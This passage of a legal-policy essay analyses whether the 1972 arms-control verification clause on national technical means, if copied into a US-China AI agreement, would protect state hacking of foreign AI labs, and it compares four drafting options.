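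France's behaviour is perhaps more telling, because France had already taken a broad view of sovereignty. In April 2025 it accused Russian military intelligence of attacking or breaking into about a dozen French organizations since 2021. It called this conduct unacceptable and contrary to the UN norms of responsible state behaviour, which are voluntary. France chose this safer complaint, which did not require it to establish a breach of sovereignty.

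Governments have been firmer about diplomatic communications. CCDCOE's *Scenario 02* analyses a fictional intrusion into consular officers' email accounts and concludes that it violates the inviolability of official correspondence. States often ignore that duty, but their violations have not changed the law, because the victims regularly condemn them and the offenders offer no legal defence. This reasoning is harder to apply to a company's files, because treaties plainly protect diplomatic correspondence, but it is disputed whether any rule prohibits harmless intrusion into private systems.

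### Intrusions into AI developers

The SolarWinds intruders also breached Microsoft, which develops AI. Microsoft found that they had viewed its source code and downloaded parts of it, including some for its cloud services. The code was not an AI model, but the legal question is similar because a foreign intelligence service had remotely copied valuable software from a private company. The United States treated the intrusion as part of the wider espionage campaign and made no separate legal complaint about it.

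In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a group it suspected was based in China had emailed malware to OpenAI employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI said the attempt failed. This is very weak evidence about the law, because a company's report is not state practice, and a failed attempt by a group whose location is only suspected gives a government little to protest about.

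Criminal charges would not add much either, because prosecuting a hacker, like prosecuting a spy, does not accuse his government of breaching international law.

### Neither a prohibition nor a permission

A general prohibition on entering foreign computers is hard to call generally recognized when so many states dispute it, including several that are often victims of intrusion. The United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand reject a ban on espionage as such, and most NATO members would probably excuse an intrusion with negligible effects. Still, the prohibition has more support than American and British statements suggest. The African Union, China and probably Iran regard entry as a breach or likely breach of sovereignty, and France and Austria come close to that view.

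The case that states have recognized a right to conduct remote espionage is weaker still. Ney argued that no prohibition exists, and Canada and New Zealand took a similar view of espionage, but none of them claimed that a victim must tolerate the intrusion. Russia denied the SolarWinds operation instead of defending a right to carry it out, and the victims expelled diplomats, imposed sanctions and cut off the intruders' access. If remote espionage is lawful, it is only because no rule forbids it.

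The choice between the two sides therefore depends heavily on the starting presumption. Britain presumes that states are free to act unless a prohibition is proven, and the proof of one for remote copying is incomplete. The African Union starts from a state's exclusive authority over its territory, so it requires proof of an exception, which is also missing. States generally recognize that authority, but they have not settled whether an operator who reaches a computer from abroad has entered the territory in a legally relevant sense.

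More statements like the African Union's could eventually create a general prohibition if state practice also changed. Even then, the prohibition might not bind Britain, which has objected publicly since 2018 and could claim to be a persistent objector.

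## Whether the 1972 words would cover intrusion into a foreign AI lab

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of AI models but cannot agree on inspectors, and they copy Article XII, changing only the treaty's name. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose such a limit for a coalition led by the two countries. Their proposal would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ basic calculations and require approval and monitoring for those that take between 10²² and 10²⁴.

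Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot count the calculations inside a data centre. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. Without inspectors, the best evidence of a violation would probably be on the lab's computers, and both governments would be tempted to look there.

The copied clause covers such an intrusion if the intrusion is a national technical means, the intruding state uses it to assure itself that the other state is complying, and no generally recognized principle of international law forbids it. If all three conditions are met, the other state has promised under paragraph 2 not to interfere with the intrusion. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable has to argue that at least one of the conditions is not met.

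### Is an intrusion a national technical means?

The word "national" causes little difficulty when a state's own intelligence service carries out the intrusion. A government that bought stolen files from a criminal group would have a weaker case, because the system that collected them would not be its own.

An intrusion also looks "technical" by the test that separates agents from machines, since the operator reaches the files through equipment and software rather than a disguise or a job at the lab. Some writers now use "NTM" broadly enough to include intrusion. The US National Academies describe NTM as "various technical intelligence assets". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, cyber espionage would be the modern equivalent of analysing Cold War satellite photographs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for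 AI* (2025) even lists "intelligence-gathering" and overflight photography, alongside satellites and seismographs, as the NTM of the early 1970s.

These descriptions are weak evidence, because none of them interprets Article XII. Taken literally, the last would let in secret agents and the U-2.

The treaty text gives better support. Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* defines an ABM system by what it does and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The drafters evidently expected the technology to change. Article XII refers only to the means at each party's "disposal", without naming any systems, and those means change whenever a party builds something new.

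The main objection is that a term can cover new equipment without covering a new way of reaching the target. The systems that both governments clearly accepted as NTM in 1972 observed from a distance. Baker, who does not class NTM as espionage, writes that electronic spying is "rarely as territorially-intrusive" as human spying. Breaking into a lab's computers is arguably an exception, since it resembles burglary more than photography.

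But the 1972 text uses the word "technical" rather than "remote". If NTM could only observe from outside, the international-law qualifier would have had very little to exclude, so the negotiators must have thought that a party could use a real NTM unlawfully. On the text alone, a network intrusion is probably an NTM, and the qualifier determines whether its intrusiveness excludes it.

An American-Chinese agreement would also need a Chinese text, and the Chinese and English texts would presumably be equally authentic, as the Russian and English texts were in 1972. A Chinese term that clearly meant observation from a distance could change whether the wording covers intrusion.

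### Checking compliance or taking a model

Article XII begins with the words "For the purpose of providing assurance of compliance". The International Court of Justice (2009) considered the effect of this kind of purpose clause in *Navigational Rights*, a case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "for the purposes of commerce". Costa Rica claimed that this covered almost every kind of navigation. The court held that, in principle, stating the purpose of a right excludes all other purposes, though a state may have a separate legal basis for pursuing them.

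By the same reasoning, the clause does not cover an intrusion made for any purpose other than checking compliance. That alone does not make the intrusion unlawful, but the non-interference undertaking does not protect it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules. By this definition, looking up the size of a lab's training runs is plainly verification, but copying a model's weights in order to use the model is not. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model.

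A state could still have reason to copy a model's weights to verify compliance with an agreement. If the agreement limited what models can do rather than how much computing goes into them, testing a copy might be the best way to find a violation. The state could then keep the copy, and it would be hard to establish why the state originally made it.

Lubin's *The Liberty to Spy* (2020) faces the same problem because it makes the legality of spying depend mainly on its purpose. Lubin argues that states may spy to protect national security or to promote international stability, for example by monitoring arms control, but that spying to advance corporate interests is an abuse. He concedes that others often have to infer a state's intention from the circumstances, and that whoever alleges an abuse has to prove it. The best evidence of why a state copied weights would be what it did with them afterwards,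 such as giving them to its own labs, but the victim might never find out.

Lubin's test is also looser than the clause's, which covers only checking compliance with the agreement. He would presumably allow a state to copy a rival's model to study a military threat, because that would serve the state's national security.

Copying the weights probably fails this step unless the agreement expressly allows it, because the intruder ends up with the model. Under an agreement meant to hold back dangerous models, giving one to another state would work against the agreement. A defender of copying could point out that satellites photographed military targets as well as the missiles that the treaty limited, and did not lose their protection for it. But those photographs did not give the photographing state any missiles.

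Reading records passes the test, but the other side may not believe the intruder will stop at reading. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, a victim who discovers an intrusion usually cannot be certain whether the intruder wants to collect information or do damage. The intruder can also change his mind. A camera satellite does not raise this worry, because it cannot alter the silo it photographs.

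The victim's uncertainty does not change the intruder's purpose. But it is relevant under a treaty whose preamble lists "the strengthening of trust between States" among its aims, because the intruder gains assurance by reducing the other side's.

### Does a generally recognized principle forbid it?

Governments disagree about whether remote copying breaches sovereignty, so neither side could point to a settled rule. But the qualifier refers to "principles", and one American defence of remote operations depends on distinguishing principles from rules.

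In *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017), Corn and Taylor observe that states have applied sovereignty differently in space, in the air and at sea. Anyone may use the orbits above another state, no one may normally enter its airspace without consent, and foreign ships may often cross its territorial waters without asking. Corn and Taylor conclude that sovereignty is a principle that guides states but does not bind them by itself, and that states have yet to decide what it requires in networks. Both wrote in a personal capacity, Corn while a senior military lawyer at US Cyber Command and Taylor after leaving a senior legal post at the Pentagon.

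This argument is stronger under general law than it would be under a copy of the 1972 clause. The clause requires consistency with principles of international law. Corn and Taylor call the principle of sovereignty "universal" and accept that it "should factor into the conduct of every cyber operation". The United States called respect for sovereignty a generally recognized principle in its commentary on the 1996 test ban. If the United States signed such a clause, it might turn what Corn and Taylor regard as guidance into a treaty obligation.

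They could reply that a principle which does not dictate results is hard to breach. A state might satisfy it by taking the other state's sovereignty into account and keeping the intrusion small. This reading is reasonable, and it would still exclude U-2 overflights, because a specific rule closes national airspace. Their critics Schmitt and Vihul accept much of the argument but insist that sovereignty itself forbids some remote operations, so it is still disputed which ones are forbidden.

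The comparison with the sea helps an intruder less than it seems to. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, foreign ships may pass through a state's territorial sea without asking permission if their passage is innocent, but it is not innocent if they collect information to the prejudice of that state's defence or security.

Lubin's defence is more direct. He argues that customary law already tolerates spying for legitimate purposes, wherever it takes place, and that the 1972 agreements set up a system of "reciprocal spying". Verifying an AI agreement would be a clear example of a legitimate purpose.

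But his theory would also justify the U-2 flights, which the qualifier most clearly excludes. He treats the U-2 incident as a turning point in the recognition of a right to spy, and cites Eisenhower's defence of the flights. If a good purpose made it lawful to enter foreign territory, the qualifier would have excluded almost nothing in 1972.

### Satellite, U-2 or planted sensor?

Without a settled rule, lawyers compare intrusions with older methods. Lubin warns that the answer then depends on which comparison one prefers, and that people can pick one to suit their policies. Hebrew University's *Cyber operations and the application of rights inherent in sovereignty* quotes Israel's deputy attorney general, who said that nobody can automatically presume that a customary rule from a physical domain applies to cyber operations. His caution applies equally to the freedom of outer space and the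 closure of airspace. The comparisons can still help if one asks what made the older method lawful or unlawful, and whether an intrusion shares that feature.

Satellites are lawful for reasons other than their operators staying in their own country, so a remote intruder cannot justify an intrusion by pointing out that he stays in his. A drone flown over another country violates its airspace even if the pilot steers it from a base at home. In 2005 Iran protested to the United Nations about two American drones that had crashed on its territory.

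Satellite photography is lawful because the camera is in orbit, where no state is sovereign, and it receives light that has already left the ground. In a network intrusion, the computer that reads the files is usually on the other state's territory, and it sends them abroad only because the intruder instructs it to.

The U-2 resembles an intrusion because it crossed a protected boundary without permission. It also shows that an entry can be unlawful even if it does no damage and has a defensive purpose. But a specific rule closes airspace by default, while networks are mostly open. Messages constantly cross borders without any government's permission, and a lab that sells access to its models wants foreigners to connect to its computers. An intruder's messages may be unlawful because of what they do, but crossing a border is not enough to make them like an aircraft in closed airspace. The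 relevant boundary is the one the lab has set up around its files, and states disagree about whether crossing it infringes sovereignty.

A planted sensor is the closest comparison when the intruder leaves software behind, but it fits badly when the intruder only reads a file and leaves nothing. Like the tap on the Troitsk cable, the software keeps collecting inside the other state after the operation that installed it has ended. It may even be more intrusive than the tap, because it runs on the lab's own processors, while the Troitsk sensors never pierced the cable. However, an officer had to go to the cable to fit the sensors, while software can be installed from outside the country.

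The comparisons count against the intruder, because the older cases depended on where the collecting equipment was, not where its operator was. But they do not settle the matter, because the equipment inside the other state belongs to the lab. Under the law of satellites, spy planes and sensors, nobody had to decide whether a state is present on foreign territory when it controls someone else's machine there.

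Lubin imagines agents who steal documents from government computers in one country while using servers in three others. The sovereignty of those three countries might also matter under the qualifier, as it did for the countries that hosted American listening stations.

### The law of 1972 or the law at the time of use

If a new agreement copied the 1972 clause, a court would look for what the new parties intended when they signed it. The clause's history would help show what the words meant, but it would not tie the new agreement to the law of 1972. The court would still have to decide whether to apply the law in force at the time of signing or at the time of the intrusion.

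The *Navigational Rights* judgment gives fairly clear guidance. Nicaragua argued that "commerce" in the 1858 treaty meant only trade in goods, which would have prevented Costa Rica from carrying tourists on the river. The court reasoned that parties who use a generic term in a treaty made for a very long period, or one "of continuing duration", can be presumed to expect its meaning to evolve. It therefore applied the word's present meaning, which includes carrying passengers for payment.

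The court took this reasoning from its 1978 *Aegean Sea* judgment, which concerned a Greek reservation about disputes over the country's "territorial status". That phrase referred to a legal concept, and the court found it hardly conceivable that the meaning of such terms in a general treaty of continuing duration would stay fixed while the law changed. In 2009 the court also acknowledged that in other cases it had kept to the original meaning of a term, as with "dispute" in an 1836 treaty concerning Morocco and the "centre of the main channel" in an 1890 agreement on an African river boundary.

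The phrase "generally recognized principles of international law" is much more like "territorial status" than like the channel of a river. It refers to the law itself, and by 1972 both governments had seen the law of outer space take shape within about ten years. The ABM Treaty also had unlimited duration.

The Interim Agreement was to last only five years, so the presumption is weaker there. But it would be odd if the two governments had meant different things by the same sentence in two agreements signed on the same day. AI agreements could differ in length too. Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt that might last decades, while a cautious first agreement might expire after a few years.

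The qualifier in a long-term agreement therefore most likely refers to the law at the time of use, so changes in the law could help either side. If more states adopted the African Union's view that any unauthorized access is unlawful, a type of intrusion that satisfied the qualifier at signing could fail it ten years later, even if the text stayed the same. If states openly accepted remote monitoring of AI labs, that monitoring could become as legally secure as satellite photography.

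The parties could also change the meaning of the words through their later conduct, because the court accepts that such conduct can amount to a tacit agreement. Secret intrusions could not have this effect, because a state that has not noticed them has not agreed to them.

### What the other side would have to tolerate

The non-interference undertaking is easy to keep for satellites, because a state only has to leave them alone. It would be much harder to keep for intrusions, because labs constantly try to remove intruders and repair weaknesses, often without knowing who was exploiting them. If the Chinese government ordered a lab to shut out an American intruder who was counting the lab's calculations, the government would breach the agreement.

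Paragraph 3 might make even encryption a problem, because the exception to its ban on concealment suits a shipyard better than a computer network.

The intruding state could soften these results. A routine repair that happened to shut out an unknown intruder would probably count as unintended interference rather than a breach. The undertaking also binds only the two governments, and international law does not ordinarily hold a state responsible for what a private company does on its own initiative. A private lab's security staff could therefore remove the intruder. The intruder would then have little protection, and the arrangement would be strange, because a company could defend itself but its government could not help it.

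The *Navigational Rights* judgment supports both sides. Nicaragua wanted a narrow reading of Costa Rica's right because the right limited Nicaraguan sovereignty. The court refused, holding that such provisions should be read like any others, but it also accepted that nobody should presume limits on a state's sovereignty over its territory. A duty to leave foreign intruders inside a country's most valuable computers would need some evidence that the parties intended it, and such evidence is hard to find in a clause that governments wrote with satellites in mind.

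Each government would also owe this duty to the other, so it seems unlikely that either would knowingly accept it. Even Lubin, who defends a right to spy, treats that right as a liberty that the victim may resist unless a treaty provides otherwise.

Article XII does not allow that middle position, because the undertaking not to interfere covers any NTM that satisfies the qualifier. The unwelcome result therefore suggests that one of the earlier steps is wrong. A court could most easily reject the step that counts an intrusion as an NTM, because doing so would not require a ruling on disputed customary law. The text alone favours counting intrusions as NTM, but given the consequences, the unchanged clause would more likely than not leave them unprotected.

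An actual dispute might not settle whether the qualifier permits such an intrusion, because both sides' complaints could fail while the law remains unsettled. A state that complained about the removal of its intruder would have to admit the intrusion, which governments seldom do, and show that it satisfied the qualifier. A state that alleged a breach of paragraph 1 would have to show that the intrusion did not satisfy the qualifier.

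### How the answer changes with place and effect

"Intrusion" covers operations that differ widely in where they collect and what they do. On a restrictive reading of the clause, any unauthorized entry into a computer on another state's territory violates sovereignty. On a permissive reading, intrusions count as national technical means (NTM), and a remote entry violates sovereignty only if it causes damage, stops something from working or interferes with the work of government. In the table, "covered" means that the method is an NTM, satisfies the international-law qualifier and is therefore protected by the non-interference undertaking.

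| Variant | Restrictive reading | Permissive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving signals outside the other state's territory | Covered | Covered |
| Entering remotely and reading records | Excluded by the qualifier | Covered if the records concern compliance |
| Leaving software that reports computing use | Excluded by the qualifier | Probably covered if it impairs nothing |
| Copying model weights | Excluded by the qualifier | Excluded if the state wants to use the model; doubtful if it only tests a copy |
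| Altering or halting a system | Excluded | Excluded |
| Gaining access through an employee | Excluded | The employee's part is not technical; later remote collection is arguable |

Receiving signals is the only variant that both readings allow. A satellite that estimated a data centre's power use from its heat would be in much the same legal position as one that photographed missile silos. Lubin reports that the Tallinn experts also saw no violation when a state intercepts communications that cross its own territory. In practice, though, heat can show that a data centre is busy but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

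Software that reports computing use would be a much better way to answer that question, because it could measure only the quantity that the agreement limits. But it is harder to defend than reading the records once, because it changes the lab's system and stays there, and the Tallinn experts disagreed about such cases. The negotiators of 1972 faced less of a conflict between effective monitoring and legality, because satellites could count most of the launchers without entering Soviet territory.

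An intruder who means only to read could still accidentally crash a training run that has been going for weeks. That loss of function may violate sovereignty even on the permissive reading. If it does, his conduct would not satisfy the qualifier, even though his purpose was verification.

Deliberately halting a system also fails because it is enforcement rather than verification. Scher and colleagues would let states disrupt dangerous AI development if necessary, but they treat this as enforcement. A state that stops a training run has already reached a conclusion about compliance and is acting on it. Altering records is worse because it destroys evidence that a verifier needs. A state might look for another legal basis for such an operation, but Article XII does not provide one.

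An employee who copies records and hands them over is an agent, even if he never leaves his desk. If he only gives operators abroad access to the network, a permissive reader could treat what they do next as technical collection. The undertaking would still not protect the employee himself, so his government could arrest him without breaching it.

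## What AI agreement proposals say and which wordings would decide the matter

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted an AI agreement whose Article X copies the 1972 verification clause, with its international-law qualifier, non-interference undertaking and ban on deliberate concealment. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). SIPRI describes many international talks on AI and security as still exploratory. Negotiators therefore have time to decide whether the 1972 wording suits AI.

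### What satellites can and cannot see

Scher and colleagues' draft forbids keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the same computing power in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations for a single training run.

Satellites can reliably find only sites much larger than the draft's threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, more than 600 times that threshold. A data centre is recognisable by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

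The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state could also disguise a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Most methods that could add to satellite pictures need some access to the other country. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures but need permission to enter its airspace. Electricity records can reveal a heavy, constant load, but the local utility has to hand them over. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them near the building. A state that acts alone and respects its rival's territory must rely mostly on satellites, as in 1972.

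Satellites can find a data centre, but they cannot count the calculations done inside it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that satellite images show a data centre's rough scale, while most details of AI development are "invisible by default" because the same chips can do many kinds of work. It also assumes that a developer can split one training run between several data centres with little loss of efficiency. A verifier would then have to know whether jobs run at different places and times belonged to the same model.

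The lab's own records of its code, data and chip use could answer that question, but listening from outside probably could not. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the data centre's internal network, which a lab can disconnect from the internet. Limits on research would be even harder to check from a distance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that AI research needs relatively few chips, and that chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much physical trace.

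Hacking is not a good way to verify a treaty, even though all this makes it tempting. Harack and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of everything a rival computes. Stolen records are also hard to use as evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that satellites and electronic surveillance produce physical measurements, which experts can check independently. But a lab accused on the basis of a stolen file can call the file a forgery, and the accuser may be unable to answer without revealing how it broke in.

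### Whether the proposals count hacking or agents as NTM

Most proposals discuss satellites, spies and hackers without settling which count as NTM. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists NTM and human sources under separate headings. (This is not the Baker who defended tolerating espionage.) He writes that under some treaties the two superpowers checked each other with satellites "and presumably spies". That fits the usual reading of the 1972 agreements, in which spies were useful but the NTM clause did not cover them.

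Harack and colleagues list "national technical means and intelligence agencies" as tools a state can use without its rival's cooperation. In a footnote, they define intelligence capabilities to include "satellite data, human sources, and cyberattacks". Satellites are the standard example of NTM, so the two categories overlap, and a cyberattack could count as both or only as an intelligence capability. Harack and colleagues had little reason to settle this, because they were asking what states could find out rather than what a treaty would protect.

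*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives hacking a more definite place. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, one of which is "national intelligence activities", including human, cyber and signals intelligence. Satellites were the main means of verification under SALT, but the paper treats satellite images only as a supplement because a state can hide a data centre from them.

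The label "national intelligence activities" omits the word "technical", so it covers both human agents and hackers. It implies no legal protection for either. Baker and colleagues call national spying the "status quo" and prefer it to letting an international agency spy, which would expose states to new risks. They suggest that weaker countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. But they call this layer adversarial and say its effectiveness is unclear.

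Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat hacking as separate from verification. They expect rival powers to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. Their chapter on deterrence never uses the term NTM. It calls espionage "unilateral information acquisition" and verification "multilateral information acquisition". By these definitions, a state that hacks into a lab to count its chips is spying, even if it only wants to check compliance with a treaty. They cite the ABM Treaty as a model for keeping both sides vulnerable but do not discuss its verification clause.

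Hendrycks and colleagues also rank hostile acts by severity. They put spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings at the bottom and stealing model weights a step higher, alongside covert sabotage. That supports treating the copying of weights as more serious than reading records, though they were ranking the risk of escalation and did not discuss the law.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and recorded which methods each would use to find hidden computing power. Six include satellites and four include human intelligence or interviews. Only two include cyber or signals intelligence: Baker and colleagues' report and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes satellites and whistleblower protection but neither cyber nor signals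 intelligence. The count is rough because it groups hacking with intercepting signals from outside a country, although the law treats the two very differently, and because it omits the cyberattacks in Harack and colleagues' footnote.

### What the draft agreement does with spies

Scher and colleagues come closest to defining NTM, which their commentary describes as "satellite imagery, signals collection, and other remote sensing". That list excludes human agents. It probably excludes hacking too, since "remote sensing" ordinarily means measuring something from a distance, though a lawyer could try to argue that hacking is "signals collection". Scher and colleagues also name cyber operations where they mean to allow them. Article XII of their draft permits "cyber operations to sabotage AI development" as a last resort, but Article X contains nothing similar about collecting information.

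But Article X also provides for the use of intelligence services. Under its first paragraph, the parties carry out verification with their own capabilities, "including intelligence community resources", and under its fourth, the United States and China build on the "pre-existing capabilities" of their intelligence services. Those capabilities surely include hackers and agents, and neither paragraph repeats the international-law qualifier.

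The United States could argue that China, by signing, had consented to whatever American intelligence normally does, which would make an intrusion lawful. China could reply that the draft only identifies who will do the verifying, and that consent to break-ins needs clearer words. China's argument is stronger, because the parties to the Open Skies Treaty gave express consent even for observation flights.

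Even if the American lawyer won, the undertaking not to interfere would still cover only national technical means, so China could lawfully expel US intruders from its networks even though the United States had broken in lawfully.

The draft gives human sources much more protection than the 1972 agreements did. An employee who in good faith gives "the coalition or a Party" credible information about a violation is a protected whistleblower. Governments may not prosecute or dismiss whistleblowers, and the parties must offer them asylum. China, for example, could not arrest an engineer who told the United States about a secret training run. The draft doesn't specify whether someone recruited and paid by a foreign intelligence service would be acting in good faith. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rewards might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

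### Four ways to write the clause

A drafter has to treat whether an intrusion was lawful as a separate question from whether a government that finds an intruder in a lab's network may remove him without breaking the agreement. Excluding intrusion by name can mean either leaving it out of the definition of NTM or banning it, so the table separates those two versions.

| Wording | May the victim's government remove the intruder? | Is the intrusion lawful? |
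|---|---|---|
| The 1972 words | Probably | Disputed |
| The 1972 words plus respect for sovereignty | Probably | Disputed, but harder to defend |
| A closed list of permitted means | Yes, unless intrusion is on the list | General law decides |
| A definition of NTM that leaves out intrusion | Yes | General law decides |
| A ban on intrusion | Yes | No |

### Copying the 1972 words

The 1972 wording would allow satellites and receivers outside the other state's territory. It would probably not protect network intrusion, and it would leave unsettled whether intrusion is lawful. Governments with strong hacking services would gain most, because they could carry on as before and choose their legal argument if caught. States with few technical systems of their own could object, as China and Pakistan did in 1996, that only powerful countries benefit.

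AI labs would also have reason to object. Scher and colleagues copy the ban on deliberate concealment but omit the exception that let each side continue its existing construction practices. That exception did not suit computer networks well, but without it a lab has even less to rely on if a rival complains about its encryption or a newly enclosed cooling plant. The lab could answer that it was protecting its secrets and did not intend to impede verification, so the concealment was not "deliberate" in the treaty's sense. It would be safer for the agreement to state explicitly that concealment without that intent is not "deliberate".

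The draft's protection for commercial secrets requires the coalition's technical body to safeguard the information it receives, but does not limit what a party may collect.

### Adding the 1996 sovereignty words

Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the 1996 test ban contains "similar language", but they do not mention that objectors to national technical means got the phrase "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States" into that treaty. The phrase would make no difference for satellites, but it could matter more for network intrusion than it did for the test ban.

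Britain denies that sovereignty is a rule that a state can break by hacking. It would find that position very hard to maintain under a treaty that requires respect for sovereignty in the use of NTM. Germany accepts the rule but excuses negligible effects, and it could keep that position under such a treaty. The requirement would therefore settle whether sovereignty limits the use of NTM, but leave open whether secretly copying a file infringes it.

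China and the African Union would probably welcome the addition, but it would put the United States in an awkward position. If the United States repeated its 1996 argument that the phrase adds nothing to existing law, China could reply that existing law must already restrict American hacking. Objecting to the phrase would seem to admit that it has some effect on intrusion.

A drafter could adopt the African Union's position by adding that unauthorized entry infringes sovereignty even if it does no damage, which would turn the clause into a ban on such entry.

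### Listing the permitted means

A list could name satellite imaging and the reception of signals that have left the other party's territory. It would have to specify where the equipment may be as well as what it does, because "signals collection" alone could describe a satellite, an embassy antenna or a tap on a lab's cable.

Unlike the 1972 wording, a list can also allow methods that general international law forbids, because governments consent to a method by listing it. Two governments could agree to a fixed number of observation flights over data centres, or to software that reports how much computing a lab uses. Installing that software is not an intrusion once the lab's government has agreed to it and the lab knows about it.

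A treaty that lists protected methods should specify whether all others are forbidden or merely unprotected. The list would also go out of date. If labs learned to train dangerous models on a few hundred chips, a list consisting mainly of satellites would protect systems that could no longer find the violations. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body update the methods for monitoring declared sites, and a treaty could use the same procedure for NTM.

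States that expect others to monitor them would benefit from a list of permitted monitoring methods, because they would know what they had accepted. Intelligence agencies would object that an opponent could use the list to learn what to hide from. That objection is fairly weak if the list names only broad categories, such as "imaging from orbit", but stronger if the list is precise enough to prevent disputes about new sensors.

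### Excluding network intrusion by name

The narrower version would change only the definition, perhaps by providing that NTM do not include unauthorized entry into a computer system in another party's territory. It would still allow everything the 1972 wording clearly allows, and it would take no position on whether hacking is lawful. A government could order a lab to remove an intruder without having to consider whether the intruder was there to verify the treaty.

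Intelligence agencies would lose little by giving up a claim to protection that they could hardly use without admitting to the intrusion. They might still object that the sentence makes hacking look improper, or that it implies other methods are acceptable. A second sentence could provide that the definition does not affect the legality of any method, listed or not.

Some borderline cases would remain. A lab employee might give a foreign intelligence service his password, and the service could then claim that its entry was authorized. The drafter could address this by requiring authorization from the lab itself or its government. A lab might also keep its files in a data centre in a country outside the agreement, which the drafter could address by covering computers that a party's companies use abroad.

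An outright ban would give labs and less powerful states more protection on paper. China has said that no state should spy through information technology, so it would find a ban hard to oppose in public. The United States, Canada and New Zealand would probably resist, because they deny that international law forbids espionage as such. A ban would also be hard to verify. Harack and colleagues point out that states often cannot tell who has attacked them, because attackers can disguise the source.

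Either version would make other sources of evidence more important. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. Scher and colleagues' draft allows an inspection of a suspected site based on "credible information" and doesn't restrict where that information comes from, so a government might still try to use a stolen file. But the inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection based on the other's accusation.

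### The case for saying nothing, and the case against

Leaving national technical means (NTM) undefined worked reasonably well after 1972, when both governments kept their satellites safe and went on spying in other ways. If the negotiators had insisted on a definition, each side would have had to defend its own secret operations or give them up, and there might have been no agreement. In 1996 the United States treated limits on its national data as a reason to walk away. Negotiators who already disagree about AI may not want to argue about espionage as well.

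Uncertainty can also help verification, because a government that does not know whether its rival has access to a lab's records may hesitate to cheat, as Helms expected of the Soviets. Hendrycks and colleagues make the related argument that espionage, along with verification, can make a standoff between AI powers more stable.

This argument justifies leaving states free to spy, but it does not require the treaty to be ambiguous about whether it protects spies from removal. The narrow definition would preserve the deterrent, because a lab still could not be sure that it had found every intruder.

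The 1972 precedent is also weaker than it looks. Both governments could leave the disputed methods undefined because satellites could do most of the counting, but an AI agreement would depend more on methods whose legal status is unclear. If the agreement contemplated sabotage by cyber operations, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, doubt about an intruder's purpose would be more dangerous.

A narrow definition looks like the best of the four choices, if negotiators can get it, because it resolves the most dangerous uncertainty without requiring them to agree on the law of espionage. If seeking even that definition threatened to end the talks, they could copy the 1972 wording, which would still protect the satellites.

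Governments could also avoid much of the problem by limiting only what they can lawfully observe. According to War on the Rocks, negotiators in 1963 could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, partly because inspections could be used for espionage. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. An AI agreement could cap the number of very large data centres and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Satellites could check much of that without anyone entering a lab's network, but the agreement would not stop a developer from spreading a forbidden training run across many small sites.
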